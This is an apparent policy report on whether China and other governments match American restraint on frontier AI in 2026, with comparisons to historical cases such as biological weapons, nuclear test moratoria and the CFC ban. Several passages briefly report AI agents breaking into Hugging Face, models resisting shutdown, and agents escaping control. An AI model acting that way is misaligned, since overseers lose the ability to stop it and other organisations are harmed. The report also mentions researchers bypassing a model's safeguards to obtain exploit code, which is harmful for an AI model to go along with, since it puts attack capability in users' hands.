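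Sheehan and Singer think that at least some of the concern about loss of control is real. Their best evidence is that the CAC presented Framework 2.0 at China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations a week later, where China promoted a different initiative. The previous version had also led to actual standards in China, which officials would have had little reason to write if the framework were mostly propaganda for foreigners. An earlier study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, gives more prominence to experts who appear genuinely worried about catastrophe. The study also found that safety comes second to economic growth.

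Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) are more suspicious in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. They see China's diplomacy on AI rules as a bid for influence, especially in developing countries. If other governments adopt Chinese standards, they say, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell there, while American companies will face higher costs and more obstacles. They argue that at home, China has viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". They advise Washington to help write international rules, because staying away would leave the job to Beijing.

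The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Wong and Fedasiuk write mostly about diplomacy, while Sheehan and Singer write about a document for Chinese officials and engineers. Framework 3.0 supports parts of both accounts. It discusses models that resist shutdown in more detail than propaganda would need, but it also promotes the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization and lists export controls by "individual countries" among the threats to AI safety. Sheehan and Singer agree that Beijing currently gives more weight to development than to risk.

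Chinese scientists who sincerely fear losing control of AI may still have no power to slow down a training run. China Media Project argues that the Party's political goals tightly constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of what the state calls safety would count as unsafe in a freer society.

Concern for regime security could still lead China to impose serious limits on frontier AI. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and a government that polices chatbots this closely has an obvious reason to fear an agent that nobody, including the Party, can switch off. But fear of AI can also lead a country to develop it faster. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, which is an argument for better defenses and perhaps for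 stronger Chinese models. The planned standards for agents will help show which concern has more influence on policy. If they become compulsory and require companies to prove before release that they can stop their agents, China will have begun to restrain its developers over loss of control as well as over speech.

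## Have foreign governments and companies answered American moves in kind?

In 2026, American companies and the American government both limited access to leading models, and Chinese companies and officials reacted within months. Those reactions are better evidence of how China responds to American restraint than its domestic rules are.

A rival's limit counts as matching an earlier one only if it is comparable in what it restricts and for how long, and there is evidence that the earlier limit caused it. That evidence could be an official citing the earlier limit, a text copying it, or a bargain in which each side's limit depends on the other's. Timing alone is weak evidence, since two companies that discover the same danger may take the same precaution without influencing each other.

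A foreign company can follow an American company in withholding a dangerous model only if it has one to withhold. If it doesn't, releasing its ordinary models isn't a refusal to follow.

### Withholding a model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic released a preview of its Mythos model only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies. It was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and wanted better safeguards before any public release. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, which would also go to only a few companies. OpenAI's limit came later, but the company planned to use an access program it already had, so it might have restricted its model even if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone.

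Chinese developers kept releasing models with open weights, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in mid-June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, suggests that both came out without close official scrutiny and that the Chinese government did not seem to check new models for hacking or biological abilities.

Neither model was clearly as dangerous as the one Anthropic had withheld, which weakens these releases as evidence that China won't follow American restraint. Kimi K3 did far worse than the best American models in the British and American exploit tests. GLM-5.2 came closer at detecting vulnerabilities, where tests by the security company Semgrep, cited by Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*, put it in roughly the same range as Claude. But finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, which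 tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, and that Anthropic's best model scored 78%.

The Chinese security company 360 responded to Mythos more directly. On June 24 its founder, Zhou Hongyi, unveiled a system that finds software flaws and called it the "Chinese Mythos". He said that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others", according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* (2026). He also said Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability, and that China could not wait for them to catch up before looking for flaws. The system had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese government had confirmed 105.

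Zhou understandably copied the ability without the restraint. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public while letting a few dozen companies, mostly American, use it to repair their software. Chinese banks and power companies got no such help, and had reason to fear whoever did have the model. From Beijing, a limit like this looks much like an American advantage. A rival is more likely to match American restraint if that restraint also makes the rival safer.

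The first good opportunity for a Chinese company to match Anthropic's restraint came on August 14, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. Anthropic had taken the same approach with Mythos to give defenders a head start.

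Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but wrote on the model's page that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". In one test of 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 produced 105 working exploits within two hours, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, and all of the improvement came from further training.

Z.ai's hold was similar to Anthropic's but much smaller. Anthropic waited nine weeks before releasing a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public with strong safeguards, and it still limits the version with fewer safeguards to approved organizations. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which it acknowledged meant giving up all control. It was already selling access to the model through its own service before then, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Two weeks may not be much longer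 than a Chinese developer would wait anyway, since Moonshot left 12 days between selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights in the autumn.

Z.ai probably copied its use of selected security partners from Anthropic, but there is no good evidence that it held back because the Americans had. It certainly knew about Mythos, because its co-founder Jie Tang had publicly promised an open rival to Fable by the end of the year. However, Z.ai's own test results would have been reason enough for a short delay, as would pressure from Beijing, where officials had been meeting with the company about its most advanced models.

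The Chinese releases also met a need that American caution had left unmet. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reported.

In July, four ChinaTalk writers forecast what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. Three gave a 45% to 65% chance of a staged release, in which ministries and trusted companies would get the model first. The fourth thought the state was more likely to keep the model secret. None put the chance of an unrestricted release above 45%. If they are right, Chinese developers will become more cautious as their models improve, though mainly because the Communist Party also fears hackers.

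### The June order and Beijing's export rules

The American government imposed its own limit in June with an order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Critics were partly right that Chinese releases had already made the order obsolete, but they usually overstated the point.

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The order followed on June 12. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)).

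When Anthropic repeated the Amazon test on other models, many weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order removed an American product without removing the ability that had prompted it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government could easily repeat the tests. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refused more harmless requests. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

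The order also coincided with the release of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai announced on June 13. SemiAnalysis dates the downloadable weights to June 16, four days after the order. For two weeks, a company outside the United States could download a new Chinese model but could not use the newest American one. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) says GLM-5.2 matches Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. That doesn't mean it matches Fable 5, and the exploit scores suggest that Fable 5 was still far ahead in its most dangerous capability. The critics were right about the particular behavior that alarmed the government, but they were wrong about the model as a whole.

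One day is too short for the order to have caused Z.ai's release. Beijing's next move is more likely to have been a response. Reuters reported on July 7 that over the previous month, officials led by China's commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models. The limits would cover both open and closed models, including some unreleased ones (Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*).

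The consultancy Trivium China directly linked Beijing's talks to American policy. It noted that Washington was working with developers to control who could use models like Mythos, and concluded that "Beijing wants a similar function" (Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026)). This is the clearest suggestion that an American limit caused a Chinese one, but it is outside analysts' judgment of what was "probably" happening. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* also describes the talks as echoing American efforts. But Beijing also wanted to keep Chinese technology out of American hands, and had already blocked Meta's purchase of Manus in April for that reason.

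China made the formal proposal in its draft export rules of October 16, which also covered biomedicine and solar technology. Its commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). If China had wanted to respond to an American limit, or to bargain over one, it would more likely have said so.

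The two governments also restricted different things. The American order stopped foreigners from using models on Anthropic's own servers. ChinaTechNews explains that the Chinese draft covers transfers of the technology itself, including its deployment on foreign servers, but not such online use. If the June order had made the same distinction, foreigners could have kept using Fable 5.

Even if China copied the June order exactly, that would be little evidence of whether it would match a safety rule. Neither measure slows anyone's research, and both keep valuable technology at home. Countries have answered each other's trade restrictions for centuries without trusting each other. The episode does suggest that Beijing watches American policy closely and can consider a comparable step within weeks when it sees an advantage.

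Washington has also been reluctant to restrict Chinese models. The Center for American Progress says in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but met resistance from American technology companies. It then exempted those models from its unpublished framework for frontier AI. American models therefore face more federal scrutiny in the United States than Chinese open-weight models. This is a fair complaint about how Washington designed its limits, but China had no part in the decision.

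### A slowdown with chip controls attached

In his September essay, Amodei proposed much greater restraint, but he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. Two days later, China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) remarks that the ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. By the time the ministry responded, Trump had rejected a slowdown.

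Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, was milder. He said all parties should promote "open and inclusive development" of AI and warned against fearmongering and vicious competition. He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

The state-run *Global Times* collected reactions from Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. A second article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quoted Ma Jihua, another telecoms expert, as saying, "No company will actually slow down." He said companies want their competitors to slow down while they keep running.

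A state newspaper chooses whom to quote, so these remarks show which objections the government is happy to publicize, but not what Chinese experts think in general. Some of the objections are good. Ma makes the same argument about American companies that Bessent made about China on September 8, when he said "the Chinese won't pause". Neither side has tried restraint, and each cites the other's expected behavior as proof that it is pointless.

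The essay was a poor test of whether China would match American restraint, because nobody in the United States had yet held back. Amodei's plan also gave China little reason to slow down. The United States would deny it the chips either way, so China would gain only a slower American industry by agreeing, and it would have to accept second place, perhaps for good. Even a Chinese leader who sincerely feared losing control of AI might have refused these terms.

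Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that Beijing would match a real American slowdown. If a government willing to match it had a 90% chance of denouncing this particular proposal, and an unwilling government was certain to denounce it, the denunciation would lower the estimated chance of a match only to about 47%.

Amodei could reply that he was addressing Washington, and that he wanted the chip controls to give democracies time to slow down before anyone had reached an agreement with China. That plan is coherent. It seeks Chinese cooperation later, from a position of strength, so Beijing's hostility in September doesn't tell us whether the plan would eventually work. But Beijing could have condemned the chip controls and still offered to discuss the slowdown. It would have given up very little by doing so, and the offer would have embarrassed Trump. It didn't make one, which is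 weak evidence that a slowdown had little appeal there.

Chinese state television had given a more useful indication of Beijing's terms around the beginning of September, in a post that outsiders widely read as setting conditions for the coming talks. It said that the two sides should distinguish security threats from technological competition, and that Washington should prove that any rules worked equally well against American companies before asking China to restrict the release of models. The post also mentioned joint testing of capabilities that could do serious harm, and possibly regulating them.

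The second condition is, in effect, that the United States go first. The Center for American Progress argues that Washington has nearly met it, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require outside audits. This is generous, since the audits don't begin until 2028 and the federal framework is still secret. Strict American rules would make Chinese restraint more likely if the condition was sincere. Even if it was only a debating point, meeting it would keep Beijing from using the absence of such rules as an easy excuse.

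### What the two governments agreed

The talks began soon afterward. In September Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, days before Xi visited Trump in Washington on September 24. Curi and Caputo reported that Bessent wanted to discuss both open and closed models. The American government had also suggested that American and Chinese companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI, according to a Reuters report that the Center for American Progress cites.

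During Xi's visit, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* reports that Bessent described the dialogue in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in November. It would let each side explain how it tests advanced models before release, and he expected the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He did not describe the alerts as an obligation or promise to limit development. In a CBS interview released the week before, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" but did not want them to leave the United States in "a deep second position". He also said China had no such restrictions, which ignores its registration rules.

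Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

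| Subject | Who described it, and how | Does it limit development? |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | The US government announced it after the September summit | No |
| Channel for serious incidents | The US government announced it after the September summit | No |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, in prepared remarks | No |
| Alerts about serious incidents | Bessent, as something he expected | No |
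| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, without details | Unknown |
| AI under human control | China's account of the Shenzhen meeting | Not by itself |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, but no written statement | No, only military use |

The last of these has a precedent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The Shenzhen version would cover far more decisions, but Bessent's statement is the only evidence of it, so neither country could easily accuse the other of breaking it.

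Neither side has limited anything that the other could copy, so none of this counts as matching. The dialogue could still make matching possible later, because each side has to know about the other's limits before it can respond to them. If American testers explained how they measure hacking ability, and China then added such a test to its registration process, China would have a comparable rule that could be traced to the American explanation.

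The incident channel depends on what each government knows about its own companies. No federal law requires an American developer to tell Washington that its agents have escaped, although California requires a report to the state. If federal officials learn of an accident from the news, they can tell Beijing little that isn't already public. A federal reporting duty would therefore make the American promise more credible, even if China never adopted one.

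Openness about accidents may influence China more than restraint does. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a "huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what American developers are seeing and what they are doing about it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework offers some evidence for this. In September, a few weeks after the findings on the Hugging Face break-in came out, the framework described a very similar case. It is only advisory, so it doesn't count as a comparable limit, but its description of the danger probably came from an American disclosure.

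### Do rules spread between other countries?

American policy also affects governments that are not rivals of the United States. If strict AI rules tend to spread among them, American restraint could have effects beyond American companies. The European Union is the best place to look for evidence of such spread, because it was the first large market to pass a comprehensive AI law.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung considered two ways the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, might spread beyond Europe. Companies might follow European rules everywhere because it is cheaper to build one product than two. Or other governments might pass similar laws, perhaps because they could copy its text or wanted easier trade with Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the law.

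South Korean lawmakers seem to have borrowed categories from Europe's AI law but written a much weaker law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, much as the European law does for "high-risk" ones. But it leaves out Europe's list of banned uses, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. European fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The South Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

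South Korea set its threshold for the most powerful models at 10^26 computing operations in training, compared with 10^25 in Europe. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the same number as South Korea, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. South Korea may therefore have copied part of an American rule that no longer existed, which suggests that even a short-lived rule can have some influence abroad.

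Japan's AI law of May 2025, by contrast, asks companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate harmful uses, but it contains no fines. The government said it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI. Japan trades heavily with Europe and had the European text available, so the mechanisms that Siegmann and Anderljung describe were not enough to make it adopt similar rules.

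Testing institutes have spread much faster than binding rules. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and South Korea had their own within about a year. China launched a counterpart in early 2025. Several governments openly modeled their institutes on the British one, so there is good evidence that Britain's example influenced them. But an institute that tests models with their developers' consent doesn't restrict anyone, which helps explain why so many countries were willing to set one up.

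Looser rules may also spread, and Britain is the clearest case. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models. In February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new administration. It still has not passed. Ministers had other problems, including a bitter dispute over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work, but the American change came before the reported delay, and people in the governing party said it mattered.

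The European case is less clear. On February 11, 2025, Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The same day, the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026, in most cases to December 2027. Both decisions came after American deregulation, and Washington had been pressing Europe to relax its technology rules.

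But Europe already had doubts about heavy regulation. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in September 2024, two months before Trump won the election, that it was holding back European technology companies. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. And the Commission did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, and gained the power to enforce them on schedule in August 2026. Washington and the American companies would have wanted Europe to abandon those rules most, which suggests that American deregulation alone does not explain Europe's retreat.

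There is one fairly good example of loosening that spread from the United States, in Britain, and a partial one in Europe. There is about as much evidence that restraint spreads, and too little overall to show which spreads more readily. There is still reason to expect loosening to spread more easily, because a government can follow an American retreat by shelving a bill, whereas following an American rule means drafting one, passing it and paying people to enforce it.

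The British case counts against the competitive argument. If British ministers delayed a law because the United States had relaxed its own rules, then American policy does affect what other governments do, and a firm American rule might remove one of their reasons for waiting. The same is not necessarily true of China, which has much less reason to please the United States. But China kept adding AI rules after Trump revoked Biden's order, so it did not copy the American retreat either.

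## When countries held back alone on other technologies, did rivals follow?

The record on AI is short, but governments and scientists have held back on other dangerous technologies since the 1950s. Among eight of the best-known cases, rivals matched the restraint fairly well in two, only partly or temporarily in three, and did not match it in three.

### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American program to develop biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years and converted the facilities to other uses. A six-month review had found that the weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage, so it lost little by giving them up.

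At first the Soviet Union seemed to follow. In March 1971 it dropped its opposition to a separate treaty on biological weapons, and in April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. But at the end of 1971 its leaders had approved a massive secret expansion of their own program, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from CISSM, a University of Maryland research center. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls the expanded program by far the world's largest. Its scientists genetically engineered bacteria and viruses to be more useful in war and learned to mass-produce Marburg virus, which had no vaccine or effective treatment.

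Other countries had little chance of detecting the Soviet biological weapons program. American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site checks from the British draft of the treaty, and Soviet officials hid the program inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organization. Western governments became suspicious after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the scale of the program only after one of its scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program existed in 1992.

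Historians still dispute why Soviet leaders pursued biological weapons. Zilinskas argues that Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, played a large part. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov thought the state would pay to catch up only if it got weapons in return. He reportedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

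Distrust also played a part. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons in secret. The historian Raymond Garthoff has written that the United States encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports through a double agent. If so, one part of the American government undermined another's effort to show that the weapons program had ended.

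The Soviet documents are still secret, and most of what outsiders know comes from civilian scientists who had no access to the highest-level decisions. Nixon's announcement clearly didn't prevent the expansion, though it may not have caused it.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumor viruses might escape from a laboratory. The pause delayed researchers' work by about seven months, and some of them lost the chance to publish first.

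Scientists in other countries also observed the American pause on recombinant DNA experiments. Britain's Medical Research Council told the researchers it funded to comply. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, including several from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the experiments with precautions matched to the risk. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but the field was small, and a scientist who broke the pause could not publish the results without revealing the violation. Historians know of no violation in open research.

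People disagree about whether the pause in recombinant DNA experiments was necessary. Several participants later thought they had exaggerated the danger, and critics say the scientists mainly wanted to keep politicians from writing stricter rules. The organizers also left biological warfare off the agenda at Asilomar, while the Soviet biological weapons program was recruiting biologists to use the same techniques. Scientists who wanted to publish observed the pause, but it had no effect on the secret Soviet program.

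### Two halts in nuclear testing

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, just after it had finished a series of tests. The United States and Britain kept testing that summer, then offered to stop for a year once talks began on October 31. After two more Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped. The halt did them little harm at first, since each had just finished a large series. According to the Arms Control Association, the peak years for nuclear testing came just before and after this moratorium.

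The moratorium on nuclear testing lasted almost three years. France, which had not joined it, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and that autumn it set off the largest bomb in history. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test. Air samples and seismometers made large tests easy to detect, but nobody in the West had noticed the Soviet preparations.

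Historians dispute whether Moscow broke a promise by resuming nuclear tests. President Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, and Khrushchev could point to the French tests. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all but underground tests, so the halt may still have helped.

Mikhail Gorbachev tried again, halting Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He extended the halt several times, finally until January 1, 1987. The Soviet Union went a year and a half without testing, while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. FBIS (1986), the US government's monitor of foreign broadcasts, noticed that Gorbachev made unusual efforts to justify the last extension to the Soviet public, and thought he might be under pressure to resume testing.

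The United States refused to join the Soviet moratorium. In December 1985 the White House said that deterrence required testing and that the Soviet Union had ended an earlier moratorium with some 40 explosions in several weeks (Reagan Library statement, 1985). American officials also said they could not verify a halt and needed some tests for Reagan's planned missile defense, known as Star Wars (Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986)). The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* added that Gorbachev had stopped only after finishing his tests for 1985.

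The objection about verification soon weakened. Time reported that in December 1985 Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating. By July 1986, American seismologists were taking measurements less than 200 kilometers from the main Soviet test site. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in monitoring because they wanted to keep testing. The American government's refusal to change its position after the seismologists arrived supports their argument.

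But the suspicion had some basis. When Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in January 1986, some of the Soviet officials who drafted the plan expected the Americans to reject it and hoped to score propaganda points, according to documents and memoirs collected by the National Security Archive (2016). Reagan took the proposal seriously, but his defense secretary called it propaganda, which shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rival's offer is sincere.

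The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and had carried out 16 tests by mid-September (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*). Its halt had not led the United States to stop testing, but people disagree about its later influence. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) credits the seismologists' visit with reviving support in Congress for a test ban. Von Hippel and Cochran helped arrange the visit, so they may overrate it. Still, within weeks of the visit, the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet halt continued, though the measure did not become law.

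### Tactical nuclear weapons

The two superpowers matched each other's restraint fastest in 1991. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. The United States withdrew about 1,000 nuclear artillery shells and 700 missile warheads from Europe, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018).

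The United States gave up little that it still wanted. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, European allies were resisting new ground-launched weapons, and American commanders thought conventional forces could now do many of the same jobs. The government was willing to carry out most of the plan even if Moscow did nothing.

Eight days later an American team arrived in Moscow to ask for a positive response. Soviet officials handed the team's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would give that evening. It went further than even the most optimistic Americans had expected. Gorbachev promised to eliminate all nuclear artillery, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to remove tactical weapons from ships. Carrying out these pledges would destroy almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads, according to the CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991).

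Gorbachev had strong reasons of his own. Hardliners had tried to overthrow him in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of small, portable warheads were outside Russia. Koch thinks the other republics were more willing to hand them over if Moscow was going to destroy them as part of an exchange with the United States. Bush's announcement therefore probably made it easier for Gorbachev to do something he already needed to do.

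Neither side could check the other's warheads. They exchanged reports, but the Russian ones grew less informative and then stopped. Nobody outside Russia knows how fully it kept its promises, and some Russian officials now deny that the pledges still count. Historians also disagree about who followed whom, since the American initiative took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to another National Security Archive collection (2016). The American results are clearer, with the US stockpile falling from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 between 1990 and 1994. Koch credits these initiatives with much of the reduction.

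### The end of most nuclear testing

In his October 1991 speech, Gorbachev also announced a new one-year halt to nuclear tests. France stopped testing in April 1992. That year Congress ordered an end to American testing by October 1996 if other countries stopped, but allowed up to 15 more tests for safety and reliability. President Clinton decided he didn't need them, so the last American test was in September 1992.

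The United States gave up fairly little by stopping nuclear tests. It had carried out 1,054 by then, according to War on the Rocks, and could study its warheads with computers and experiments that caused no nuclear explosion. China had much less data. It carried out seven more tests between October 1993 and July 1996, bringing its total to 45, and then announced a halt. France resumed for six tests in 1995 and 1996 before stopping for good. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in September 1996.

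China eventually matched American restraint on nuclear testing, but almost four years late and after getting the results it wanted. An earlier freeze would have locked in a large American advantage in knowledge. The American law had allowed for such a delay, and Clinton ignored the last Chinese and French tests.

*The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) pointed out that by the end of 2019 no nuclear-armed state was conducting test explosions. Sensors around the world can detect all but the smallest explosions, so the remaining dispute is about those. The State Department concluded in 2020 that Russia had conducted experiments with some nuclear yield. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that these probably helped Russia improve its weapons while the United States gave up the same benefit. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian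 Nuclear Testing* answers that the charge against Russia was new in 2019, and that a senior American official had told Congress in 2015 that only North Korea had tested with a nuclear yield in this century.

The American halt to nuclear testing has lasted more than thirty years, but it could end quickly. In autumn 2025 President Trump called for new nuclear tests, though his energy secretary then said that the United States was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025)).

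### Aerosol cans

The United States has also held back alone for environmental reasons. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all aerosol sprays, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants, some of them cheaper, and many shoppers had already stopped buying sprays with CFCs.

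Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted bans similar to the American ban on CFCs in aerosols. The European Community, whose companies were the main competitors of American producers, agreed in 1980 only to cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30% from the 1976 level. By the mid-1980s, growing use in refrigerators, foams and solvents had offset much of the reduction. The contents of spray cans were easy to check, and production figures and air samples gave a rough check on the total amount of CFCs.

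Historians disagree about how much the American ban contributed to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that limited CFCs worldwide. Some think the ban made Americans believe the problem was solved. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 probably mattered more than the ban. But American producers, who had already lost their aerosol business and feared more rules at home, endorsed international limits in 1986 because these would also bind their European competitors. A national rule can therefore give companies a reason to want their foreign competitors to face the same rule.

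### Anti-satellite tests

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In April 2022, the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests. It gave up little by doing so, because it had not destroyed a satellite since 2008 and could still develop the missiles.

More than 30 countries joined the United States in pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly supported the pledge by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China against. But most of the countries that joined had no such tests to give up. Russia, China and India, the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite in a test, have not joined.

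Anyone with a good radar can see the debris from a destructive anti-satellite test. Neither Russia nor China had carried out another by the end of 2024, but this is weak evidence that they are quietly following the American pledge, because China's only such test was in 2007. The pledge is too recent for historians to have settled much. Supporters hope it will make the tests unacceptable. Russia and China object that it does not restrict the weapons themselves, and they want a treaty on weapons in space instead.

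### Which conditions went with matching?

The table compares the eight cases. "Military value" means the value to the country that was supposed to follow.

| Who held back | Could others see whether a rival followed? | Cost of stopping | Military value | Main actors | Did rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, biological weapons, 1969 | Hardly | Low | High, in Soviet eyes | Two | No, the Soviet Union expanded in secret |
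| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Yes | Moderate | High | Two | No |
| US, tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Poorly | Low | Falling | Two | Yes, though Russia's compliance is uncertain |
| Scientists, recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Partly, through publication | Low | Low in open research | Perhaps a few hundred scientists | Yes, in open research |
| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Mostly | Low at first | High | Three, then France | Yes, for almost three years |
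| Soviet Union, France and US, nuclear tests, early 1990s | Mostly | Low for the US, higher for China | Moderate | Five | Partly, China after a delay |
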